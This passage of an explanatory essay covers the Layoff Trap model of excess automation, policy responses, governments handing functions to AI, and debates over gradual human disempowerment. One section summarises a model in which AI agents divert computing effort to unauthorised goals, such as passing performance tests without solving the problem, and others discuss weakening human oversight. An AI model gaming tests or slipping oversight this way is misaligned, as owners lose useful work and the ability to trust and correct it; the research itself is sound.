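Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas used their model to test several other policies that might remove the incentive to replace people if a limit doesn't. They found that most help people after layoffs without reducing the number of layoffs.

A **universal basic income** goes to workers whether or not they have lost their jobs. It raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount but doesn't change what a firm saves or loses by automating one more task, so automation stays at 66.5%. If new firms can enter the market, the payment may make matters worse, because higher profits attract more competitors and each then bears a smaller share of the lost demand. Wage insurance for people who lose their jobs works differently because it replaces some of the lost spending.

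A tax on all profit, at 30% for example, doesn't change which level of automation is most profitable. A firm keeps 70% of its profit at any level, so it still earns the most at 66.5% automation. The revenue can support displaced workers, but the tax itself doesn't discourage firms from replacing them.

**Retraining** reduces the excess by helping people recover their lost wages. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their wages instead of 30%, the lost demand would fall from 0.35 to 0.2 per task and the excess from 31.5 to 18 points. The excess would shrink because the joint optimum would rise to 50%, but firms would automate slightly more, 68% instead of 66.5%. Retraining makes automation less harmful to incomes, but it would not keep people in the roles they held.

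Sharing profits with workers returns some money to the firms' customers but has little effect on automation. Even if workers received nearly all the profits, firms in the example would automate about 63.6%. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, because most of the extra spending would go to its competitors.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas favours a sovereign wealth fund that gives people a stake in the growing share of income that goes to capital. Imas expects the fund to keep demand strong without discouraging investment the way a tax on AI companies would. In the Layoff Trap model, such a fund would work much like profit-sharing. It could protect living standards well, but firms would go on delegating work to AI at nearly the same rate.

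Workers can negotiate severance pay, which makes layoffs more expensive for their employer. But most of the lost demand harms other firms, whose workers have no claim to bargain over. An agreement among the firms would address that harm, but it would be hard to keep. If five of the ten firms made a pact, they would cut their automation to 52.5%, while the other five stayed at 66.5% and earned more. Each member would do better by leaving. Rivals also can't easily see how many tasks a firm has automated, and a firm that has dismantled a department can't quickly rebuild it as a concession.

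The only policy in their comparison that removes the excess is an automation tax, charged on each task moved from a person to a machine. The right rate is the part of the lost demand that falls on rivals:

tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315 per task.

The tax lowers the gain from automating a task until each firm chooses 35% automation on its own. If AI also produces more than people do, the tax has to be higher to offset competition for market share.

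Firms would probably oppose the tax unless they got the money back. At 35% automation, it costs each firm 11.0% of a wage per task, averaged over all its tasks, while the firm gains only 6.1% by stopping there. Without a rebate, each firm would be worse off than in the trap, where it gained 1.2%. With a full rebate, it would keep the 6.1%, but the government would have no revenue from the tax to spend on retraining. A tax in one country could also push automation abroad, which is a reason to consider an international one.

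In Banerjee and Wang's model, temporary measures can sometimes work. If both outcomes can sustain themselves, a subsidy for human teams or a tax on unattended AI could end once enough firms had rebuilt their staff. If automation is profitable whatever other firms do, a temporary measure fails for the same reason as in the Layoff Trap.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The example assumes that workers spend half of their income on their own sector's product, which is far too high for most industries. People who settle insurance claims don't spend half of their wages on insurance. If they spent 5%, the lost demand would be 0.035 per task and the excess would be about three points, so the trap would almost disappear.

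Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. It does make more sense to treat the "sector" as a large part of an economy with thousands of firms, each of which ignores almost all of the lost demand. But that makes the basic model's assumption that owners spend none of their profits in the sector less plausible. Across a whole economy, much of the money that owners and AI suppliers receive would return as demand for something, though not necessarily for anything that people make. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend more, the excess shrinks but usually does not vanish.

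Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, modelled a whole economy in which wages, prices and savings adjust. In the model, automation lowers total consumption when low-skilled workers are heavily exposed and have trouble moving up, when AI makes existing equipment obsolete, and when few people own the gains. It raises consumption when productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. Bayraktar's rough reading of American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two cases. An economy on the favourable side could automate heavily and become richer, so the Layoff Trap is one possible outcome among several.

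Falling prices could also limit the damage. The research firm Citrini published a popular scenario in which layoffs and AI investment feed each other without limit. The economist Albrecht objects in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. In the Layoff Trap model, firms make the same quantity of goods however much they automate, and the price drops until customers have bought everything. The losses are therefore losses of money income, and a person whose income held steady could buy more than before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the gain in consumption when AI produces more. Albrecht's objection therefore weakens the prediction of a collapse, but cheaper goods do not give people back the tasks they used to perform.

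A company with half the market would bear more of the demand lost to automation than a small rival would, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the most excess automation in fragmented industries that use very capable AI. In one version of their model, wages can fall, which makes AI less attractive. But each firm still ignores most of the harm it causes, and automation stops completely only when people earn little more than the machines cost.

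The absence of new kinds of work matters more. The basic model assumes that people recover a fixed share of their lost wages, 30% in the example. If new occupations let them recover all of it, there would be no excess automation, and if the new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little. Earlier technologies often led to better jobs eventually, though many people who lost their jobs suffered large and lasting losses.

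In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) models AI as both creating and destroying work, with three possible results. New tasks may absorb the displaced workers, labour's share of income may settle at a lower level, or layoffs and weak demand may reinforce each other until that share collapses. The result depends on how fast AI capability grows, firms adopt it and new work appears. This makes a stronger economic case for pacing than the Layoff Trap does, because slower progress would give new work time to catch up with displacement. Chen calls the model a stress test and does not predict a collapse.

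No direct evidence yet shows that firms are in the trap. The main sign would be profits falling during mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March 2026 that too few workers had been displaced for this to show. They describe a vulnerability, and the effect might remain too small to detect if people found new work quickly enough.

### Lost income and lost control

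The Layoff Trap model explains why firms would automate more than is good for them and why workers would lose income, but it does not explain loss of control. In every version of the model, human owners choose the level of automation, and the AI does only the tasks they give it. A government could tax automation at the right rate and still have an economy in which AI made most of the important decisions.

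An economic crisis caused by AI and a loss of control over AI can occur separately, and Chen calls them "logically independent". Relative disempowerment would take away people's control without making them poor. Conversely, a company could dismiss most of its clerks while its directors went on making every important choice. Lost wages are only part of the problem, though they do weaken people's influence.

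*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents an economic model of lost control. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it from useful work to a task the owner never authorised, such as passing a performance test without solving the actual problem. The owner knows this may happen but can't directly prevent it.

Markets partly discourage AI agents from diverting effort away from useful work. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer people to work alongside them, and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that cares partly about profit diverts less. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms at once. That risk reduces the expected reward for useful work more than the reward for diversion, so it weakens the market's restraint on agents.

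In Pinter's simplest version, firms install too much AI capacity (the amount of AI they run) because each ignores the risk it adds for the others, and a small coordinated cut in capacity would make people better off. A training cap or capability ceiling does not restrict capacity. The result is fragile, because in an example with two sectors, a charge on AI capacity helped in one sector and did harm in the other. Pinter's estimate that diversion is currently low has thin support, since it relies on parameter values suggested by AI models.

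Firms also have reasons to keep people in charge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a finding by Athey and colleagues that employees put less effort into gathering useful information when an AI often makes the decision. A company may therefore do better by leaving the decision to a person, even when the AI predicts outcomes more accurately. A bank's loan officers, for example, have little reason to keep learning about local businesses if a model decides every application. This works against the competitive pressure to delegate to AI, at least where people know things that the AI does not.

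Even at AI companies, people still make the most consequential decisions, such as setting the broad direction of research and approving model releases, although they have handed more of the other work to AI, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The paper treats handing over these decisions as "a step change in Loss of Control risk", since an AI agent with that authority could approve other agents that lack adequate safeguards.

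Keeping a person formally in charge may not be enough if nobody pays that person to look closely. Wharton researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that oversight becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A reviewer who finds an error in every tenth file has a reason to read carefully, but if only one file in ten thousand contains an error, the firm has to pay much more to keep the reviewer attentive. A limit that kept AI somewhat unreliable could therefore help preserve human oversight. But firms would still try to make permitted systems more reliable at particular jobs by fine-tuning them and adding automatic checks, and each success would make it harder to justify paying a human reviewer.

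## Why do governments and cultural producers hand functions to AI?

Competition between firms explains only part of the handover to AI. An insurer that refuses to automate can lose customers to a cheaper rival, but a tax office has no rival for its taxpayers. Governments also respond to foreign rivals, tight budgets and the appeal of AI officials that always obey. In culture, the change comes largely from individual choices, such as people using AI companions without any business pressure to do so.

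### Rivalry, budgets and obedience

Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence, economic planning or regulation to fall behind states that give AI more authority. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a more general version of this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that a new technology only makes new ways of living possible, and a society can ignore it for a time, but once one group uses it to gain a military or economic advantage, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

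Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. He says Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannons and said he would return with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could hold out for so long only because the sea made it hard to invade.

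An international agreement could protect governments much as the sea protected Japan, if it kept their rivals from gaining an advantage. A training cap would prevent advantages that come from better models, but not advantages that come from using permitted models more widely, for example to plan military operations or manage industry.

Few cases are as clear as Japan's, and Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined. Most governments react to a threat they expect, so it is hard to tell how much adoption is necessary. The expectation may be enough to drive adoption, since warnings about falling behind an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics.

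Time pressure is the main reason to expect automation in the armed forces. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Suppose one country's system can choose a response to an attack in seconds, while its opponent's officers need ten minutes to confer. The opponent then has a reason to let its own system act first and inform the officers afterwards. Each government might prefer to keep people in charge but fear being the only one that does. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so each may overestimate how much the other has automated.

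Budget pressure also encourages governments to hand functions to AI, even without a foreign rival. AI may be expensive to install but cheaper than staff in the long run. It can also apply a rule consistently and put a new regulation into effect almost at once. Once a ministry has cut its staff, the remaining officials may be unable to handle the caseload without AI, which makes the change hard to reverse.

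Governments may also replace officials with AI because they want their orders obeyed. Human officials can take bribes, build up their own power or disobey an order they think is wrong. An AI system that its operators fully control does none of these things. Citizens would benefit from less bribery, but they would also lose the protection of a tax inspector who refuses to investigate the president's opponents.

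### What governments have needed people for

A government that taxes wages collects more when its people are productive, so it has a financial reason to provide schools, roads and reliable courts. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful institutions look after ordinary people because they generate taxes or profits and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting.

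Armies have also given people influence over governments. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research finding that governments that needed motivated soldiers and skilled workers had reasons to educate the public and extend political rights. Soldiers and police also come from the population they are supposed to control. If a government mistreats that population too badly, soldiers and police may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would make such refusals less dangerous to the government, and could let it stop a protest before many people had joined.

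Clerks matter because they use their own judgement when they apply the law. A housing officer might give a family another week to find a missing document. Software could apply the deadline exactly as written, so the government would no longer depend on the officer's willingness to enforce it.

Competition between states may make it hard to preserve these arrangements by choice. Drago and Laine explain this with a model from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by Morgan MacInnes and colleagues. In this model, technology determines which forms of society are possible, rivalry eliminates those too weak to survive, and people can choose only among the forms that remain. The following invented scores illustrate the idea.

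| Form of state | Competitive strength | Citizens' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Repressive state without AI | 5 | 3 |
| Democracy without AI | 8 | 8 |
| Democracy that uses AI but still depends on its people | 9 | 9 |
| Automated state that hardly needs its people | 12 | 4 |

Suppose a state survives only if its strength is within two points of the strongest possible rival's. Before AI, the democracy survives and the repressive state doesn't. After AI, only the automated state survives, and welfare falls from 8 to 4, even though AI also makes a better democracy possible. If an agreement held the automated state's strength at 11, the democracy that uses AI would survive too. A limit could therefore matter a great deal, unless existing AI had already given the automated state too large an advantage.

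MacInnes and colleagues give historical examples from metalworking of technology concentrating and spreading power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies, which spread power more widely and was followed by a fall in economic inequality. Cheap AI might be as widely available as iron, but unlike iron weapons, which needed soldiers to carry them, it might not need people to use it.

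The model probably overstates the pressure on states today. Conquest has rarely eliminated a country since 1945, and a government can survive for a long time with a less competitive economy. It may still lose influence, investment and skilled workers, so some pressure remains.

### Does oil show what happens when states need people less?

Rentier states get most of their income from oil or similar resources instead of taxes on their people's work. Drago and Laine use them to explain the "intelligence curse", in which powerful institutions lose their incentive to invest in people once AI provides the income. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's state revenue. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the share of revenue from AI companies towards that level as a sign that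 the intelligence curse had begun.

They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, and has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace the officials and soldiers as well as the taxpayers, and it would not run out.

But states with similar oil income have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor autocracies in the 1970s, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty.

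Eibl and Hertog attribute such generosity partly to the threat of revolt, which can persuade a ruler to build a welfare state. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from an automated government, because surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt much less dangerous to rulers. If they are right, Oman's success depended on a form of influence that AI could remove.

Norway did even better. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, but the country was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it discovered oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

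Some researchers reject the idea that resource income favours autocracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed countries over long periods instead of mainly comparing countries with each other. They found no association between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and many of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined the same data, which went back to 1800, and agreed that there was no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept most of the income from oil in poorer countries. Governments took control of that income in the 1970s, largely by nationalising the industry. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The difference was fivefold when they counted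 only larger producers.

Their reply supports the theory for recent decades, but in a narrower form. They found that oil income helped autocracies last, not that it destroys established democracies. The oil record is therefore a stronger warning for autocracies and weak democracies than for countries like Norway. It can't show what would happen if a state also stopped needing soldiers and clerks, because no oil state has done so.

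Profits from AI go first to the companies that sell it, and many countries have no large AI company to tax. In such a country, automation could reduce revenue from wage taxes without giving the government a replacement. The government would be poorer, but it would not have gained a rentier state's independence from its citizens.

### How rivalry weakens domestic rules

A country could respond to these pressures by restricting what its firms and offices may delegate to AI, but competition with other countries makes such rules harder to pass. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a widespread belief that a country must give up AI safeguards to stay ahead of its rivals. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China. The ban, which did not become law, would have covered state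 rules on automated decisions as well as those on AI models.

Abiri argues that the belief is mistaken even on its own terms. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gives up safeguards for speed may gain only a brief lead. He adds that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and that weaker oversight makes every country less secure.

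These objections are more convincing for the race to build stronger models than for the use of AI at work. A rule that kept people in charge of loan decisions might raise banks' costs for as long as it was in force, whether or not any country held a technological lead. Legislators would then hear that foreign banks were cheaper, and that argument would still apply under an international cap on training.

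### What public offices have already handed over

American state governments now use AI to run unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits, according to *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026). City governments are giving AI agents similar work, including benefits claims and document checks (*AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, PYMNTS, 2026). The AI's role can range from sorting papers to deciding a case. People still make the final decision on appeal, since federal law entitles anyone denied unemployment benefits to a fair hearing, but the first decision stands for the many applicants who never appeal.

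Federal agencies also use AI to help write regulations. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported concern that this could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. An official must still issue each rule, and a court can strike it down if the agency fails to give adequate reasons, so agencies have an incentive to employ people who understand the rules. However, Kulveit and colleagues warn that politicians could keep formal authority while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

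An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said staff cuts have made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning to have a person check or approve what AI does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The department is also among the recipients of an $83 million round of federal technology funding that covers AI agents and faster environmental reviews (Will, 2026, *New TMF investments*). Its managers still decide where to use AI and which results to check, but with fewer staff they can check fewer results.

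Governments have been more careful about nuclear weapons, and several have given assurances that a person will decide whether to launch them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

The civilian cases show that budget cuts and slow services are enough to make governments delegate functions to AI, even without an arms race. A government under those pressures may look for the cheapest adequate model instead of the most capable one.

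### Why culture can change without a rival

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, customs, stories and habits that compete for attention and spread by imitation. Until now, all of them have depended on people. A useful recipe or a good way of settling disputes helped the community that adopted it. A harmful ideology could also spread, but if it badly damaged its followers, it lost the people who spread it. AI weakens this check on harmful culture because it can produce, select and pass on cultural material without needing people at every step.

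Individual choices drive much of this change, and no foreign power or competing firm has to force them. Someone who is lonely at midnight can reasonably turn to a patient, affectionate AI companion when no friend is awake, even if a close friend would be better company. It can also be reasonable for a student who can't afford a tutor, or a patient on a long waiting list for therapy, to use AI.

People who spend more time with AI companions may have less time for their friends, who then have more reason to get companions too. Network effects also apply to media. As more discussion and entertainment pass through AI, people who avoid it miss more of what others share. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people might eventually need AI in order to take part in some areas of culture, much as they need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

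Media companies also have commercial reasons to use AI, since it can produce stories, songs and pictures cheaply and adapt them to each customer. Recommendation systems then select which works reach people, and human creators already adjust their work to suit these systems. A musician might shorten a song's introduction because the system is less likely to recommend songs that listeners skip.

AI can also pass cultural material on to later AI. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and defensive personality that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1, could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but a pattern can spread this way partly because machines reproduce it easily.

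Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would be less able to change the direction of a culture in which AI makes most of the books and films. They don't consider such a culture obviously bad, and people might enjoy it. They compare people's position in it with that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce vibrant art with modern tools but have little influence within the surrounding states. To track the change, they propose measuring how much widely consumed content people still create, and how common and deep relationships with AI have become.

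### Which pressures would a training limit leave alone?

A training limit would mainly reduce governments' fear that a rival will train a stronger model. If inspectors could show each government that no rival was doing so, governments would not need to automate in preparation. They would still fear that a rival would give existing models more authority over its army or economy.

Under international limits, governments would still face budget pressure to hand work to AI, and that pressure would grow if permitted models became cheaper to run. Governments would also still be drawn to officials who obey, because a system doesn't have to be the most capable model available to send out tax demands or watch cameras in place of people who might refuse. A low limit might still protect senior officials whose work was too difficult for permitted AI.

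Slower frontier development would give people more time to learn which cultural uses of AI harm them, as they have slowly done with spam and social media. But AI companions would still be cheap and always available, and network effects would still draw in people who would rather not use them. Companies could also keep fine-tuning permitted models to hold users' attention longer.

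## Does handing functions to AI have to cost people their influence?

People often hand over work without losing control of their affairs, as when a patient lets a surgeon operate or a pension saver lets a fund manager choose shares. If delegation to AI worked the same way, firms and governments could automate as much as they liked without disempowering anyone, and preventing disempowerment would be no reason to limit frontier AI. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument have given several reasons to think delegation to AI could work this way.

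### Owners and voters who stay in charge

One view is that people could let AI run companies, as very capable staff, and live comfortably as the owners. Shareholders of a large company already do almost none of its work, and few follow it closely, but they receive the profits, elect the directors and can sell their shares if they dislike the results. Voters similarly have influence over ministries without doing their work. The law also favours people, because an AI system can't own property and whatever it earns belongs to someone else.

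Millidge (2024), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, doubts that owning capital would keep people in control of a competitive AI economy. His main example is the landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. These landowners seemed well placed to own the factories and railways too, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players.

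One reason was that the new wealth took forms that landowners neither held nor understood. Most of the growth went to new firms, many of which started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so landowners had no chance to buy a large share. Investors today could miss out in the same way even if they hold index funds, which mostly track established companies. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Americans could not buy a direct stake in the AI company xAI through their retirement accounts, while the sultan of Oman could buy one.

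Small losses also compound. Suppose the existing owners capture a fraction *r* of the value created in each economic generation, and newcomers get the rest. After *n* generations, the original owners' share of the economy is about *r*ⁿ. If *r* is 99%, their share halves after 69 generations. Millidge thinks the real figure is probably below 50%, and even 50% would leave them with about 3% after five generations. The formula is rough because it ignores the wealth owners already had, which is reasonable only when growth is very fast. This disempowerment is relative, since the owners could get richer in every generation while their share shrank.

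Ownership can preserve power for decades. According to a textbook from Macmillan, a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land in the mid-nineteenth century, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of that century. Individual aristocrats lost little in material terms, although their class declined as urban wealth grew. The wealth that landowners missed out on went to other people, who could own factories and stand for Parliament. AI agents could take the place of these newcomers only if people changed the law or let AI control property that legally belonged to someone else.

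Managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and shareholders can usually prevent only the worst abuses. AI managers would work faster and be harder to follow, so Millidge expects that people could lose practical control while still owning nearly everything.

How badly oversight would fail depends on what the owners need to check. The hypothetical insurer that settles a million claims a year could have people read one file in a hundred. At half an hour per file, that is 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time clerks. Such a sample would show whether the AI was underpaying customers, but not whether it was right to leave the flood insurance market or to sign a contract that made the firm dependent on one supplier. To judge decisions like these, the directors would have to understand the alternatives about as well as the AI did, before rivals had acted. A capability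 ceiling might keep the AI's reasoning within human understanding, but the AI would still make decisions faster than the directors could review them.

Millidge would allow AI agents that do limited tasks under human instruction, but would use regulation to prevent AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and pay for their own operation. He sees little commercial reason to build such independent systems. A reader of his essay disagreed, pointing out that an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who can't. The reader's argument is more convincing, because a firm that has automated its clerical work saves still more by automating the planning of that work.

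Another reader accepted Millidge's history but thought that good alignment would change the outcome. This reader argued that the aristocrats would have kept their position if the share of industrialists and workers wholly devoted to enriching them had matched their share of the capital. The aristocrats never had staff like that, but people with well-aligned AI might.

### AI that works for the person it serves

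In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) proposed giving every person an AI representative that would advise them and act on their instructions. It could invest a family's savings as skilfully as a bank invests its own money, and warn the family if shareholders were losing control of managers or voters were losing control of a government. It would also tell users when they were making a mistake by their own standards. Greenblatt thinks this would mostly solve the problem if it happened early, while people still had power for their representatives to use.

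A company that sold AI representatives might train them to favour the company. To prevent this, Greenblatt would require AI developers to give outsiders enough access to retrain their models in depth. Rival providers could then compete to offer the version that served its user best. Independent bodies would inspect the access, or hold a copy of the model and provide the access themselves. This resembles rules that separate a telephone network from the companies selling services on it. Another safeguard would block help with biological weapons.

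Some alignment researchers regard corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction, as an extension of its user, more like a pair of glasses than an employee. If they are right, people who delegate to it give nothing up, so gradual disempowerment never begins. Nobody yet knows how to build a general-purpose system of this kind.

Kulveit (2025) replied in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* that representatives would help only at the margin, because states and corporations also pursue goals and would have AI too. For illustration, he divided the world's agency, or capacity to pursue goals, into 60% for individuals, 20% for corporations and 20% for states.

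His example can be extended with invented multipliers. Suppose AI doubles what individuals can do but makes corporations and states four times as effective, because they no longer have to get thousands of employees to cooperate. Individuals go from 60 out of 100 to 120 out of 280, so their share falls from 60% to 43%, even though every representative has served its user faithfully and every user can do more than before. If AI helped individuals more than organisations, their share would rise instead, but nobody has measured which it helps more.

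Competition can also lead firms to a result that none of them wants, even if each firm's AI serves it faithfully. In the Layoff Trap, a perfectly loyal AI adviser would still tell its firm to automate more than is good for the firms as a group. It might also suggest a pact to stop automating sooner, but each firm would be tempted to break it.

Advisers could help if they made promises easier to check, for example by inspecting one another's records without revealing trade secrets. Greenblatt agrees that AI-assisted contracts and coordination would be valuable, but thinks they would be tricky to advance now. The disagreement is largely about whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more capable, since better negotiators may find better bargains but also better threats and ways to cheat.

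Corrigibility also raises the question of who can make the corrections. A corrigible tax system accepts correction from the ministry that runs it, not from the citizen whose accounts it examines. Such AI would suit a government that wanted obedient officials. Corrigibility therefore solves the problem only if ordinary people, and not only ministries and employers, have corrigible systems working for them.

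One reader of Greenblatt's post also argued that representatives would arrive at the wrong time. While human skill still affects how well people use AI, a corporation with a legal department will get more out of it than a tired worker with no interest in politics. Once AI is so good that skill no longer matters, it can also do the worker's job, leaving the worker little to bargain with. The same reader expected any government that distributed representatives to demand that they put its laws first, and then to rewrite those laws.

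Another reader replied that powerful parties, agencies and companies have competing interests, so some would resist if others tried to corrupt the system. This makes representatives more promising in a country where power is divided than in one where a single party controls the courts and the data centres. Kulveit similarly concludes that people would also need a state designed to preserve their influence.

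### Can redistribution replace wages?

If AI makes the economy much richer, governments could pay people enough to live well without work, as Plan A's citizen's dividend would. A small share of the wealth might be enough. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* estimates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, that wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift was worth $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take almost four centuries at 3% growth a year, but only eight years if wealth doubled every six months, as some people expect after AI can do all human work.

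Trammell argues that under full automation, a global and highly progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to keep inequality from growing extreme, unless the rich become far more philanthropic than they have ever been. Developing countries might depend on this tax most. They usually catch up with richer countries by importing machines and know-how that make their underused workers more productive, which won't help once workers add nothing to production.

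These plans assume that people still own the capital, or at least control the governments that tax it. *Dos Capital*, a reply to essays of this kind, challenges that assumption and suggests that how wealth is divided among humans may be the wrong question. If AI systems held the wealth and made the decisions, there might be no one with both the power and the wish to redistribute it.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that redistribution solves an economic problem by giving the state more to do, even though the state is one of the institutions that people are losing influence over. For example, a household that earns $60,000 a year and pays $12,000 of it in tax has an employer that needs its work and a government that needs its taxes. After automation, the household pays no tax and receives $48,000 a year from the government, so it has as much to spend as before. But it now depends on the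 government for all of its income, and the government no longer depends on it for taxes. Neither an employer nor the treasury loses anything if the household is unhappy, and the treasury would save $48,000 a year by not paying it.

Pensioners show that people can depend on the state for their income and still have considerable influence over it. They pay little tax on wages and can't go on strike, but in many democracies politicians hardly dare to cut their pensions, because they vote. However, pensioners live among workers who pay for the system and expect to benefit from it later, and those workers can strike. If nearly everyone lived on state payments, they would have only the vote and the courts to protect them. That might be enough in a strong democracy, much as Norway's institutions survived its oil wealth, but it would be little help under a government that could ignore an election.

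Governments could reduce this dependence by giving people shares or other property instead of a monthly payment. A government can stop a payment by changing its budget, but it usually has to go to court to take someone's property. Owners would still depend on the state to respect their property, and Millidge's argument about diluted ownership would apply to small shareholders even more than to aristocrats.

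In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine conclude that institutional solutions alone would not be stable, and favour technology that keeps people economically useful. Greenblatt objects that firms already have huge incentives to make people more productive with AI, so extra effort would add little. He says it might not even prolong the period in which people are useful, because the same tools speed up AI development. If he is right, neither redistribution nor better tools for workers would reliably preserve people's leverage, although redistribution could still keep them out of poverty.

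### Would people let it happen?

Gradual disempowerment would take years and happen largely in public, so people would have many chances to stop it. Jedlička argues that such scenarios never explain why people wouldn't stop it. His August 2026 critique examines two of them, the one by Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks, in which an abrupt event causes a catastrophe, with accumulative risks, in which less severe harms build up. Her scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and rights violations. Together they weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a series of events causes an irreversible collapse. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, institutions may instead keep working efficiently but no longer serve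 people.

According to Jedlička, both scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Lost wages reduce people's political influence, for instance, which makes wages harder to protect. He thinks a realistic scenario also needs feedback in the other direction, in which people notice a harm, decide who is to blame and organise against it. Drawing on a metaphor from the historian Roland, he adds that technology may make a change possible, but people decide whether to adopt it.

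He describes several ways the path could change. People act on what they believe about a technology, even when they are wrong. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that bring it down, and workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American film industry unions have gone on strike over AI. Many workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than textile workers were.

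Jedlička also thinks countries would respond differently. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment directly, so he thinks varied outcomes are more likely than a global and permanent loss of influence. Within each country, some people would become attached to AI and defend it, while others would resent being watched or steered by it. As evidence of such attachment, he cites an experiment in which young children formed strong bonds within days with robots that responded to touch but could not speak.

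He calls a sufficiently strong reaction a "social singularity", a break in how society develops that people cause because they expect very powerful AI. It could redirect AI before those systems exist.

The critique makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less plausible, but its claim about mechanisms is only partly right. Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions adopt AI, and the Layoff Trap model expresses part of that explanation in equations. They explain less well why resistance would fail. They expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a revolt, but that assumption may hold more readily in a police state than in a democracy.

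Resistance also gets its force from other people's dependence on those who resist, and delegation to AI removes that dependence. A strike by screenwriters hurts a studio because the studio needs scripts. Once the studio can make films without writers, the writers can still protest, but they can't stop production. People would therefore have the most power to resist early on, when the harm was still small and easy to dispute. Jedlička himself accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that governments might suppress the unrest and so entrench the existing order. He also accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

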